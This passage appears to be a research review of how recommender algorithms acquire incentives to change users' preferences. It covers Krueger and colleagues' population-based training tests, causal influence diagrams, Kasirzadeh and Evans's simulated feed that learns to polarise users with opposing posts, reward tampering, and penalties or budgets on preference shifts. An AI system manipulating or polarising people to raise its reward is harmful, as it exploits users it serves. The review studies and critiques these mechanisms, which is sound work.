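A second control experiment had no outer loop. It used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of each action's value and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. In this version, each estimate was the average of the rewards that immediately followed that action, and the learner chose at random 10% of the time. Because the learner had nothing to observe and gave no weight to future rewards, it was a standard bandit algorithm. Many recommenders use more elaborate versions of this kind of algorithm.

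The learner tends to repeat its previous action, so cooperation usually follows cooperation, for a reward of 0, and defection usually follows defection, for a reward of −1/2. If the learner were equally likely to have cooperated or defected before, regardless of its current action, defection would average 0 and cooperation −1/2, and the learner would defect.

This can keep a learner cooperating. The learner occasionally defects at random after cooperating, which earns it 1/2 and raises its estimate for defection. If that estimate overtakes the one for cooperation, the learner switches to defection and earns −1/2 each time, so the estimate falls until it is below the one for cooperation again. In 3 of 5 runs, the learner went on cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time, and in runs of this kind both estimates stayed around −0.07. In runs where the learner settled on defection, the estimates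 were about −0.45 for defection and −0.92 for cooperation. The cooperation persisted when the researchers extended the original 3,000 steps to 50,000.

The failure was rarer in a larger set of 30 runs that included those five: 10 learners mostly cooperated. All 30 runs also started in a way that favoured cooperation. The researchers set the first "previous action" to cooperation and gave each learner one invented memory of receiving −1/2 for defecting. Without such a start, learners always ended up defecting.

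Even so, the result matters for Russell's claim that bandit algorithms will change their users. Under special conditions, a bandit that gives no weight to future clicks can settle into behaviour that increases clicks only through its later effects. A discount factor of zero therefore does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which does not change the reward. Several learners train in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and after every step each learner moves to another copy. If there are more copies than steps between the outer loop's selections, no learner returns to a copy before the next selection.

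With swapping, a learner that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma test still loses 1/2, but the benefit of 1 goes to the next learner to arrive. Cooperation therefore raises another learner's score, which makes the outer loop less likely to copy the cooperator. Swapping also breaks the correlation that sustained cooperation in the bandit, because a learner's reward now depends on what another learner did on the previous step.

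In both unit tests, it cut the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of plain learners. The main exception was a population of 10 with selection after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With Q-learning, no learners cooperated most of the time.

The method assumes that copies of the environment don't affect one another and that a learner can do well in all of them with the same behaviour. Both assumptions hold in the unit tests, but both may fail for groups of real users, since people talk to members of other groups and the groups may want different things.

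### The news simulation

The unit tests contain nothing that resembles a user, so Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each step runs as follows:

1. The simulation draws a user type, with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of that type's loyalty.
2. The recommender, a small neural network, estimates the chance that this type will click on each kind of article. It picks the top article at random, using those chances.
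3. The user clicks on an article, with probabilities that depend on the type's interests.
4. The type's loyalty changes by 0.03 times its interest in the top article.
5. The type's interest in the top article rises by 0.003. The simulation then rescales the type's ten interests so that their squares add up to 1.

The loyalty rule represents self-selection, in which people use a service more if it shows them what they like. The rule works quickly. If a type's interest in the top article is 0.5, 100 visits raise its loyalty by 1.5, which multiplies its weight in the draw by about 4.5.

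Krueger and colleagues justify the interest rule with the illusory truth effect, the finding that people are more likely to believe a claim they have seen before. But the studies they cite are about belief, and they say only that greater interest "presumably" follows. In the simulation, a user's interest in the top article rises even if the user dislikes it, so simulated users never get tired of a topic.

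In the news simulation, the top article has no effect on the click that immediately follows, at least in the equations as printed. The recommender can therefore raise its accuracy on the current click only by predicting better, and any gain from changing its users comes later. In Chaney's and Mansoury's simulations, by contrast, a high rank made people more likely to choose an item.

The researchers ran 20 trials. In each, 20 recommenders learned to predict clicks, starting with identical user populations that then developed separately. In one version, the recommenders only trained. In the other, an outer loop also compared their accuracy every ten steps and copied the best over the worst. The loop didn't change the recommenders' settings, and both versions used the same random seeds, so the copying was the only difference between them.

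Copying made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further from where they began. The mix of users changed faster too, although a single user type usually dominated the service after a few hundred steps.

More accurate recommenders might cause more drift just because they show people their favourite topics more often, so Krueger and colleagues also compared the two versions at equal levels of accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, the recommenders with copying had changed both the mix of users and their interests more than the plain ones. At low accuracy, they had changed both less. They conclude that only fairly strong recommenders can take advantage of the incentive.

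That comparison is suggestive, but it averages over all time steps, and drift accumulates. A recommender that reaches 70% accuracy early and stays there contributes many later steps, when its users have drifted a long way, while a slower one contributes few. Some of the difference could therefore come from how long each version spent at a given accuracy. The equations as printed also can't produce the reported accuracies. With ten interests whose squares add up to 1, no user type clicks on its favourite kind of article more than about 24% of the time, so the experiments presumably used a different scale or click rule.

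Context swapping failed here. Without copying, it mainly slowed learning, and with copying, it made no noticeable difference to the speed or extent of the drift. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the method doesn't suit this environment because the user populations diverge, so the best recommendation in one may be wrong in another.

### Readers who leave and readers who change

The 2020 paper stresses that drift is built into its simulation. Interest in the top article always rises, so any recommender changes its users' tastes. Even random recommendations did so when Farquhar, Carey and Everitt re-ran the simulation in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). The original experiments showed that changing the training algorithm can increase the drift even when the users, the kind of recommender and the measure of accuracy stay the same. An engineer who added population-based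 training to save time could therefore alter how a recommender affects people without changing its objective.

The simulation is weaker evidence that unit tests can predict which algorithms will do this. Krueger and colleagues say that the algorithms that failed the tests also revealed the incentive in the news service, but they tried only one of those algorithms there, population-based training, alongside plain learning. They did not try the bandit that sometimes failed the prisoner's dilemma test.

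The incentive to lose users also depends on how a service measures success. Accuracy is a proportion, so it can rise while the service shrinks. In the example of 100 users, accuracy rises from 70% to 90% when the unpredictable half leave, but if each user clicks once a day, correct predictions fall from 70 a day to 45. A company that counted total clicks or viewing time would usually regard that as a loss. The simulation omits this loss because it draws a user at every step, however disloyal the users have all become. If the unpredictable users stayed and became predictable, correct predictions would rise from 70 a day to 90, so a service that counts totals could still gain by changing people's tastes.

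The news simulation provides weaker evidence about changes in taste than about the loss of readers. In the ten steps between selections, a user type's interest in an article can rise by only about 0.03, while its loyalty can change by up to 0.3. The outer loop could therefore hardly reward a recommender for changes in taste made during one interval, though it could reward changes that had built up over many. Krueger and colleagues found consistent results only when loyalty changed faster than interests and the service began with a roughly equal mix of user types. They conjecture that the outer loop is under pressure to exploit the shift only if tastes change smoothly. Their results leave open whether copying the most accurate recommenders would also speed up changes in taste on a service whose users rarely leave.

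## User tampering and causal diagrams of recommendation, 2021 to 2023

Krueger and colleagues had to train an algorithm to find out whether it would act on an incentive. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, addressed the simpler question of whether such an incentive could exist at all, and showed how to check this from a causal diagram, which shows what affects what. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, drew such a diagram for news and social media feeds. They used it to define "user tampering", in which a recommender raises its long-term reward by altering its users' opinions, and they trained a simulated recommender that appeared to do this.

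### Reading an incentive off a diagram

A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node: squares for the system's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else in the model. An arrow into a circle or diamond means that the first node can affect the second. An arrow into a square shows information the system has when it makes that decision. The arrows can't form a loop, so anything that changes over time needs a new node at each step.

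In Everitt and colleagues' recommender example, the system decides which posts to show and is rewarded for clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, because some are more appealing than others, and indirectly, by changing the user's opinions. A separate node in the diagram represents the user's earlier opinions.

There is an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if the system's influence on X matters to its reward. The formal condition is that, for every optimal policy, some alternative decision d makes

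E[U, with X as it would have been under d] ≠ E[U],

where E[U] is the expected reward given what the system has observed. The decision d affects the reward only through X, and the system otherwise does what it would have done anyway.

The earlier feed that chose between news and outrage is an example if its schedule of ten posts counts as one decision. The best schedule is all outrage, which gets 7.0 expected clicks. The same ten posts would get only 4.0 from a user whose tastes were what they would have been after ten news reports. Because the two numbers differ, the feed has an instrumental control incentive on the user's taste for outrage.

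To have an incentive to control a variable, a system must be able to affect it and gain from doing so. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program that would always gain if its opponent resigned immediately but may have no way to make that happen. Similarly, a user's original opinions affect clicks, but no post can change what the user thought before seeing it.

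Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision to a reward through X. The incentive cannot exist without such a path, whatever the numbers are. When there is a path, some numbers produce the incentive, but others may not. For example, lowering the ceiling on outrage clicks to 0.5 leaves every arrow in place but removes the incentive, because the feed then does best by showing only news, and the user's taste for outrage no longer affects its clicks. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a diagram can show that such a goal is absent but not that it is present. Diagrams also can't show which of two incentives is stronger.

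### Alice, Bob and the missing node

Kasirzadeh and Evans begin with the usual reinforcement learning description of a feed. The state S is the software's record of recent recommendations and clicks. This record and the action A affect the next record. The reward R comes from comparing the two records, since a click appears as a difference between them. In this first diagram, an action can affect rewards only through the record of what users click on, as the designers intend.

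The first diagram leaves out users' opinions, which the paper shows with two students who have just joined a platform. Alice and Bob have each seen the same three articles about student politics and clicked on all of them. Alice is interested in politics, whereas Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. Their records are identical, so the diagram gives them the same chance of clicking on an article about federal politics, although Alice is more likely to click. The diagram therefore needs a node, θ, for each user's hidden opinions, with an arrow from θ to the next record.

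Kasirzadeh and Evans then add an arrow from each action to the user's opinions at the next step, because what people read may change their interests. This creates paths such as

A₁ → θ₂ → S₃ → R₂.

The first recommendation affects the user's opinions, which affect whether the user clicks on the second recommendation, and that click affects the second reward. The diagram now allows an instrumental control incentive on opinions under Everitt and colleagues' rule.

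The story of Alice and Bob justifies only the first of these arrows, because two users can have different hidden opinions even if recommendations never change those opinions. The second arrow is a plausible assumption, and the whole result depends on it.

In this diagram, a change in opinions can affect the next reward but not the current one, so a system trained only for the current reward has no incentive to change opinions. But an engineer who diagrammed only the inner loop of population-based training would miss the incentive that the outer loop reveals.

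Everitt and colleagues proved their rule only for diagrams with a single decision, and *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) also notes this limit. A feed makes a decision at every step, but the limit matters little here because one can treat the choice of a whole policy as a single decision, as in the outrage example.

### Learnable and exploited tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering *learnable* for a recommender if it has an instrumental goal to affect the user's opinions at some step. Having such a goal requires both an instrumental control incentive on those opinions and some way of influencing them that would raise the expected reward.

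A recommender *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one state, it has learned to recommend something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend if recommendations could not affect users' later preferences.

The first definition concerns whether changing users would increase the system's reward, and the second concerns whether the system has learned to behave differently because users can change. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that practically all leading recommenders that use reinforcement learning can learn to tamper with users. Their diagram doesn't establish this, because it can't show that changing users' opinions would raise the reward on any actual platform.

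### Reward tampering and transition tampering

The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues covers a related problem, in which a system interferes with the process that computes its reward. In their example, a program moves around a grid and should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. Its reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake. Visiting the user corrects this, while stepping on certain squares directly changes the value of rocks or diamonds. The best plan for an ordinary learner is to make both valuable and collect everything.

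When a feed that earns one point per click changes its users, it changes the chance that a recommendation leads to a click, but each click is still worth one point. In reinforcement learning, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next are called transitions, so Kasirzadeh and Evans describe user tampering as "transition tampering".

They argue that most of the fixes for reward tampering won't work for recommenders. The 2019 paper considers three kinds of system that depend on the same assumption:

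- One judges future outcomes by its present reward function, while allowing for the fact that this function may later change.
- Another treats the user's feedback as evidence about a fixed goal.
- A third uses the reward function that would have resulted if a safe policy had been in charge.

The guarantees for all three require that the intended goal has no direct effect on the state of the world. In a recommender, the user's opinions correspond to the intended goal, and they affect the state because it records the user's clicks. Without that record, the system couldn't learn which recommendations succeed.

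This invalidates the guarantees, but the ideas behind them may still be useful. Scoring recommendations by the tastes a user would have had under a safe policy might still weaken the incentive, and path-specific objectives are a later, related approach.

One fix that does not need the assumption is for the system to plan as if its present reward function would never change. For recommenders, this resembles a proposal in *Agent Incentives* to reward a system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original tastes. In the outrage example, the feed would then choose news. The model would have to learn from posts offered one at a time, so that its predictions did not include the effects of earlier posts. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that tastes also change for other reasons. If a user becomes interested in politics independently of the feed, a system with an outdated model will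 keep showing too little political content.

They suggest combining several models, each representing a different group, such as users, creators or society at large. The model for users would not plan ahead, but the others could. This would not necessarily remove the incentive. A model that plans ahead for creators could also gain by changing what users like, since a path would remain from its decisions to its reward through users' opinions.

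The boundary between the two kinds of tampering depends partly on how one describes the system. According to the 2019 paper, social media algorithms would be tampering with the reward process if, as has been hypothesized, they influence users' emotions to get more likes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues likewise treat people's changing preferences as part of the reward function. Under either description, the outrage feed gains the same three clicks by changing its user.

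### A feed with three political sources

For their simulation, Kasirzadeh and Evans built a feed that makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The feed earns one point per click and hardly discounts later ones (γ is 0.999). It sees only how many posts from each source it has shown and how many of them the user clicked on. There are five types of user, who start with these chances of clicking:

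| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, the simulation multiplies the user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts by a random number p, which is greater than 1 on average. Right-wing users respond to left-wing posts in the corresponding way. No other recommendations change users' opinions, and centrists' opinions never change. The appendix allows click probabilities to rise to 1, but the researchers capped them at 0.75 in the experiment because they thought it unrealistic for users to click on every post from their own side.

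Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the feed by Q-learning, this time with estimates that included later rewards, and picked a user at random for each episode of 30 posts. Recommender researchers mostly use deep Q-learning, which stores the estimates in a neural network. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the simpler form because it provably converges on the best policy. The proof assumes, however, that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next, and the example of Alice and Bob shows that a record of clicks doesn't.

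The researchers then ran 10,000 episodes with each user. For left-wing users, the trained policy typically had three stages:

1. In roughly the first quarter of the episode, it tried out centrist and left-wing posts, which helped to identify the user's leaning.
2. In the second quarter, it mainly showed right-wing posts, although these users rarely clicked on them.
3. In the second half, it mainly showed left-wing posts, which the user was now more likely to click on.

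It did the reverse with right-wing users. With centrists, whom it could not polarise, it mostly followed their original tastes.

The second stage is the best evidence of tampering. A left-wing user clicks on a right-wing post only 10% of the time, but would have clicked on a left-wing post at least 30% of the time. If the policy were showing right-wing posts just to learn more about the user, it would make sense to show them in the first stage.

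Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested the policy on four users who were not in the training set, two with more extreme views and two "anti-centrists", one leaning each way. The same three stages appeared. This is a limited test of whether the strategy generalises, because the new users followed the same polarisation rule and the policy received only their click counts, which could easily match those of users in the training set.

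### What the polarising was worth

Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the learned policy with a simple baseline that recommends at random for the first ten posts and then always picks the source with the highest click rate so far. The baseline earned similar rewards. They find this more concerning, because training kept converging on the polarising policy even though a policy that did not exploit tampering could do about as well. The result could also mean that the incentive to polarise was weak.

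The comparison doesn't settle this, because the baseline polarises users too. About a third of its ten random posts come from the side a partisan user opposes. If each of these raises the chance of a click on the user's own side by 10%, three of them take a strong-left user from 40% to 53%. If each raises it by 30%, three are enough to reach the cap of 75%. The two policies could therefore get similar rewards even if polarising users increased reward a lot, because the baseline's reward would rise too.

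How many clicks this strategy gained depends on p, whose average the paper doesn't state. Showing a strong-left user only left-wing posts yields 12 expected clicks. If p is always 1.1, showing seven right-wing posts and then 23 left-wing ones yields about 18. If p is below about 1.026, even one right-wing post loses more clicks than it gains. These figures assume that the user's leaning is known from the start, so a real learner would gain somewhat less.

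A better comparison would use the hypothetical policy from the second definition. One could train the same algorithm on users whose opinions never change, then try the resulting policy on users who polarise. The difference in clicks would measure the gain from tampering. Kasirzadeh and Evans didn't train such a policy, so they inferred exploitation from the three stages instead of testing their definition directly.

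They retrained the feed several times and got nearly the same policy each time, which suggests that polarising users did bring some advantage in their environment. But with unlimited training in a small simulation, an algorithm can find even a slight advantage. On a real platform, random noise might hide it, as Freitas-Groff argued about Russell's claim.

### Does opposing content polarise people?

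Kasirzadeh and Evans based the polarisation rule on research by the sociologist Christopher Bail and others. For *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018), Bail, Argyle and colleagues surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They offered a random subset $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organisations and others on the opposing side.

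Republicans who received the offer became more conservative by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale of policy views. The estimate was 0.60 points for those who followed the account closely enough to answer every question about its messages, but there were only 53 of them. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but the change was not statistically significant.

This is weak support for the simulation's rule, which applies equally to both sides. The experiment also measured opinions in a survey, while the rule concerns clicks, and a Republican who becomes more conservative does not necessarily click on more conservative posts. The automated account posted about 720 messages in a month, whereas the simulated feed could gain from a handful of posts. Bail and colleagues caution that their participants were paid to pay attention and that opposing views may not polarise people in other settings.

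Later experiments mostly did not find the effect. Levy (2021), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, randomly offered Facebook users subscriptions to liberal or conservative news outlets. News from the opposing side reduced hostility towards the other party and had no detectable effect on political opinions. Casas, Menchen-Trevino and Wojcieszak (2022), in *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side Shows Scarce Boomerang Effects*, tested a case where polarisation should have been especially likely. They asked liberals to read articles on sites such as Breitbart, and conservatives to read articles on sites such as Mother Jones, six times in twelve days. The participants' policy views did not become more extreme, even among people with strong political identities. Hostility towards people with different views increased slightly on some issues, but this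 result disappeared once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

Opposing content can have the reverse effect. For *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, Broockman and Kalla paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN for four weeks in 2020. They told Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight* that these viewers, most of whom supported Donald Trump, came to rate him slightly less favourably than a control group did. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) found that adding credible news from ideologically diverse outlets to people's feeds reduced hostility between parties. The outlets covered a range of views, so that experiment did not isolate the effect of opposing content.

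If opposing posts moderated people instead, showing them after the profiling stage would not increase clicks in the simulation. The feed would mostly show partisan users what they already liked, much as an ordinary recommender does. The polarising strategy therefore depends on the simulation's rule that opposing posts polarise people, which most of the later evidence contradicts. The more general result doesn't depend on that rule. If some kind of recommendation reliably makes later clicks more likely, an algorithm that plans ahead can learn to use it from click counts alone, without an explicit model of users' opinions.

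### When harmless behaviour counts as tampering

The second definition compares the learned policy with one trained in a world where recommendations don't affect preferences. The two policies can differ for innocent reasons. As in Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example, a system that plans ahead may avoid overselling headlines to keep its users' trust. If recommendations couldn't affect users' opinions, the system would gain nothing from this restraint and would learn to show clickbait. Under the definition, the system that avoids clickbait is therefore exploiting user tampering.

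The same applies to a music service that varies its recommendations so that listeners don't tire of a favourite band. If their tastes couldn't change, it would play the band all the time. Kasirzadeh and Evans also use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably. A news site would therefore also count if it showed readers an explanation of the budget before its report on the budget vote because that made them more likely to read the report.

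The definition can apply to a system that has no incentive to change anyone. For example, the state of the myopic outrage feed might record how many outrage posts it has shown. After two, the user is more likely to click on outrage than on news, so the feed learns to show outrage in that state. If posts couldn't change the user, it would learn to show news. Because the policies differ, the feed exploits tampering by the second definition, although tampering is not learnable for it by the first. This contradicts Kasirzadeh and Evans's statement that tampering can occur only where it is learnable.

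A difference in a single state is also a very easy condition to meet. Learning algorithms involve chance, so two training runs in the same world will often produce policies that disagree somewhere. A practical test would need to compare many runs in each world to check whether policies differ more between worlds than within them.

A stricter definition would fix some of these problems if it required the system to give up immediate reward in order to change its users. This would exclude the myopic feed, which always shows the post more likely to be clicked. It would still include the system that gives up clicks today to keep its users' trust, because the incentive has the same structure whether the change is good or bad.

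## Estimating and penalising preference shifts, 2021 onwards

Kasirzadeh and Evans's result depended on the rule they wrote for how their simulated users changed. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed using platforms' records of what people saw and picked to learn how users change. A company could then forecast how a new recommender would change its users' preferences before launching it, and train the recommender to change them less by penalising shifts. The penalty covers any shift in preferences, including one that a myopic system causes by accident.

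They tested the method on simulated users, because nobody can observe the true preferences of real people and check the forecasts against them.

### Inferring preferences from choices

The method starts from the choice model described earlier, in which β sets how closely users' picks follow the value they put on each item. Suppose that half of a music service's listeners value a jazz track at 1 and a pop track at 0, and the other half do the reverse. If β is 1 and the service offers one track of each kind, listeners pick their favourite kind 73% of the time. Someone who picks jazz once is therefore a jazz lover with a probability of 73%, and someone who picks it twice with a probability of 88%. After one jazz pick, the chance that the same person picks jazz again is

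0.73 × 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.27 ≈ 0.61.

The first product covers the case where the listener loves jazz, and the second covers the case where they love pop but picked jazz by chance.

Carroll and colleagues train a neural network to make inferences of this kind when preferences can also change. The network takes as input the lists of items a user saw and the items they picked. It outputs a probability distribution over the user's preferences at the next step, which the choice model converts into a forecast of the next pick. Training adjusts the network so that its forecasts fit the actual picks. The data don't include preferences, but if people who are shown a lot of jazz go on to pick it more often, the network can forecast their picks well only if its estimates of their preferences shift towards jazz.

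The inferred preferences depend on the choice model, and choice data can't fully settle which model is right. Only the product of β and the difference in value between options affects what people pick. A listener who picks jazz over pop 73% of the time may value jazz 1 unit more with a β of 1, or 0.5 units more with a β of 2. If the same listener's picks become more consistent, the cause could be a stronger preference or less randomness (a higher β).

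Carroll and colleagues argue that inferring hidden preferences would be too hard without some assumption like this one. When they gave the network a somewhat inaccurate β, its estimates remained nearly as good as the best possible ones, but larger errors in β made them worse. A wrong choice model also predicted new picks less accurately, so a company could use its prediction errors to improve the model. Those errors would not help it choose between two models that predict picks equally well but imply different preferences.

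### Forecasting the effects of a new recommender

Once trained, the network can stand in for users of a recommender that no one has launched:

1. The network estimates a user's current preferences from the user's history.
2. The new recommender produces a list of items.
3. The program draws a pick at random, using the probabilities that the choice model gives.
4. The program adds the list and the pick to the history and returns to the first step.

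Averaging many such runs gives a forecast of how preferences would develop.

These forecasts start with people whom the existing recommender has already influenced. To estimate how their preferences would have developed under a different recommender from the start, a second network infers their initial preferences from their later choices, and a third predicts how those preferences would have changed under the other recommender. These estimates were somewhat less accurate than the forecasts.

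A new recommender may also show sequences of items that no past user saw. Carroll and colleagues hope that the network will still forecast well if its training data come from many different recommenders.

### Safe shifts and the penalty

Carroll and colleagues do not try to define a harmful shift. They choose some shifts that they consider reasonably safe and measure how far a recommender's effects depart from them. If xₜ is the item that the user picks at step t, uₜ the user's preferences under the recommender, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ the preferences after a safe shift, the distance is the expected value of

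Σ (xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ).

Both terms measure the value of the same items. Bob, the user in the earlier example whom a system converts to conspiracy theories, now picks posts that are worth a lot under his new preferences and little under his old ones, so the distance is large.

This measure is zero whenever both sets of preferences value the picked items equally, however much they differ otherwise. It can be negative if the items suit the safe preferences better than the user's actual ones. It is therefore not a distance in the ordinary sense.

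The paper uses two baselines for safety. The first is the user's initial preferences. The paper calls this baseline "very crude" because it treats every change as a possible problem. The second is the natural preference shift, meaning how preferences would have changed without the recommender. Ideally, this would be the shift in a person who could see and take in everything on offer. Since no such person exists, the paper substitutes a user who receives random recommendations, which at least removes the influence of the recommender's own choices.

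The penalised system maximises engagement minus a weight ν₁ times the distance from initial preferences and a weight ν₂ times the distance from natural ones. Let E be the value of the picked items under the user's current preferences, I their value under the initial preferences and N their value under the natural ones. The objective is then

E − ν₁(E − I) − ν₂(E − N) = (1 − ν₁ − ν₂)E + ν₁I + ν₂N.

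The experiments gave E, I and N equal weight (ν₁ = ν₂ = 1/3). The system therefore does best with items that would please the user under all three sets of preferences.

### The simulated users

Each item is a point on a circle, and so is each user's set of preferences. An item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the two points, so it is 1 if the item matches the user's preferences exactly, 0 if it lies at a right angle to them and −1 if it lies on the opposite side. All users' preferences start near 130°.

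β varies around the circle, with peaks of 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°. With a random feed, a user at 80° picks items worth about 0.45 on average, and a user at 270° picks items worth about 0.86. Moving a user from 80° to 270° therefore nearly doubles engagement without better recommendations, because the user chooses more consistently. This builds Russell's argument about predictability into the simulation.

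The simulated users' preferences change by a rule adapted from an economic theory by Bernheim and colleagues, in which people tend to adopt preferences that will be convenient for them. The users expect future lists to resemble the current one, but they overestimate the share of its most common items. If a list is 60% jazz and 40% pop, they expect 77% jazz in future. They then tend to adopt preferences that such lists would satisfy.

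The researchers generated 10,000 ten-step histories, trained the networks on 7,500 of them and tested the networks on the rest. In half of the histories, the lists concentrated on randomly chosen parts of the circle. In the other half, 80% of the lists were spread evenly around the circle, as a random recommender's would be.

These data suited the method unusually well. About 40% of the lists were the ones the network would later need to forecast natural shifts. The lists also didn't depend on the user, so the data amounted to a randomised experiment. On a real platform, what people see depends on the data the platform already has about them.

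### What the penalty achieved

The table gives each system's total score, averaged over 1,000 runs. "RL" means long-horizon reinforcement learning. The systems in this table trained directly on the simulated users.

| Value of the picked items under | Myopic | RL | Penalised myopic | Penalised RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
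| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Unpenalised RL earned the most engagement by concentrating users' preferences around 270°, while the preferences of users given random recommendations drifted towards 80°. The myopic system also moved preferences towards 270°, but less strongly. Penalised RL kept them much closer to both baselines.

Engagement with the penalised RL system was about 30% lower than with unpenalised RL. The paper calls this "slightly lower", but few companies would consider a 30% drop slight. Engagement was only about 8% lower than with the myopic system, so how much a company would lose depends on the system it uses now. The penalised myopic system did better than the plain myopic one on every measure, including engagement, which suggests that preference shifts can sometimes be reduced without losing engagement. However,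 the paper describes the behaviour of penalised myopic systems as somewhat arbitrary.

The rise in the sum from 6.33 to 16.05 shows that the training worked, because the penalised system was trained to maximise that sum. To show that users were better off, the researchers would have needed a measure that played no part in training. They also plotted users' preferences over time, and the penalised system's effects look less extreme. But they did not compare the system with a simple rule, such as always showing users what they liked when they arrived.

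That comparison would have been useful because penalised RL may have been doing something similar. The items its users picked were worth 6.21 under their initial preferences but only 5.28 under their preferences at the time, a distance from initial preferences of −0.93. The system therefore suited people's old tastes better than their present ones. Kasirzadeh and Evans had raised the same problem with systems that rely on an outdated model of the user.

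Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that RL would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and that real settings may differ. The natural baseline also worked well partly because random recommendations led users to 80° and RL led them to 270°. If both had led users to 270°, this baseline would have given little reason to object to RL.

A company could not train directly on users' true preferences, so the researchers also trained RL systems inside the learned model of users. The penalised system scored 15.52 on the true simulated users, close to the 16.05 from direct training. This is the paper's best evidence that the method could work without access to users' true preferences.

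The learned model was less reliable for evaluating unpenalised systems. It estimated a sum of 8.91 for the RL system in the table, when the true figure was 6.33, and 7.17 for an RL system trained inside the model, when the true figure was 3.36. Both errors made a system that shifted preferences look safer than it was. The model still ranked the penalised systems well above the unpenalised ones. The paper gives no estimated scores for the myopic systems, so it doesn't show whether a company using the learned model would discover that RL was worse than the myopic system it replaced.

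### Choosing a baseline

Measuring a distance from natural preferences requires a baseline, which is an assumption about what would have happened without the recommender. There are several possible baselines, and the table shows how much the choice matters for the earlier feed, which gets 7.0 expected clicks from ten outrage posts. It lists how many clicks the same posts would get if the user's taste for outrage had instead developed under each baseline.

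| Baseline | Expected clicks on the ten posts | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Chronological feed, in which each post has a 20% chance of being outrage | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| Random feed, in which each post has a 50% chance of being outrage | 6.1 | 0.9 |
| A rival's feed that shows only outrage | 7.0 | 0 |

The feed and the user are the same in every row, but the measured shift ranges from large to none.

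A random feed reflects whatever people upload. Carroll and colleagues spread content evenly over the circle in their simulation, but on a real platform a surge of outrage or spam would also show up in the random feed, and the resulting tastes would count as natural. A chronological feed depends on whom the user follows and gives more space to accounts that post often. Using a rival as the baseline makes the rest of the industry the standard, so if every company shifted preferences in the same way, none would appear to shift them.

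The baseline could also be no platform at all. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite a randomised study in which people whose access to Facebook was removed before the 2018 US election consumed less news and became less politically polarised. By that baseline, Facebook had increased both, and whether this counts as a safe shift depends on how one weighs the two.

Using initial preferences as the baseline removes the need to estimate what would have happened otherwise, but it makes every acquired taste suspect. A system may also have to act deliberately to keep preferences from changing. In the model in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022), a system that always recommends the item closest to a user's tastes gradually moves those tastes to that item. The paper therefore considers rewarding a system for how closely users' present tastes match their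 original ones. Carroll and colleagues reject this as an aim in itself because they don't want a system that works to stop people from changing.

*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* argues that no analysis of causes can separate welcome shifts from unwelcome ones. One of its authors dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them. If a recipe site gave him a taste for them, his preferences would differ from both his initial ones and those he would have developed with random recipes, but he would be pleased. The paper proposes learning what people want to want, and asking them before changing their preferences, much as film ratings warn viewers about what they will see. It concedes that a recommender might then try to change what people want to want.

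### Influence budgets and paired training

A penalty lets a recommender trade influence for engagement. If a shift brings in enough clicks, the system will accept the penalty and cause it anyway. Kanwal and Tran propose a fixed limit instead. At each step t, they compare the average preferences that a recommender would produce with the average under a baseline, and call the difference Δₜ. The recommender is acceptable only if

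Σ Δₜ ≤ B, and Δₜ ≤ δ at every step,

where B is a total influence budget and δ is a cap.

Because Δₜ is the gap from the baseline, not the change since the last step, a shift keeps using up budget for as long as it lasts. Suppose a recommender moves a user's preferences by 0.1 on the first day and has no further effect. If the shift lasts, it uses 0.1 of the budget every day, and a budget of 1 runs out after ten days. Measuring from the baseline also means that a recommender could make the entire permitted shift in one step, so δ doesn't limit the speed of change, although Kanwal and Tran describe it that way.

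Comparing averages can also hide large effects. If a feed made half its users more left-wing and half more right-wing by the same amount, the average would stay the same, and the feed would use none of its budget. A company would have to compute the gap for each user separately.

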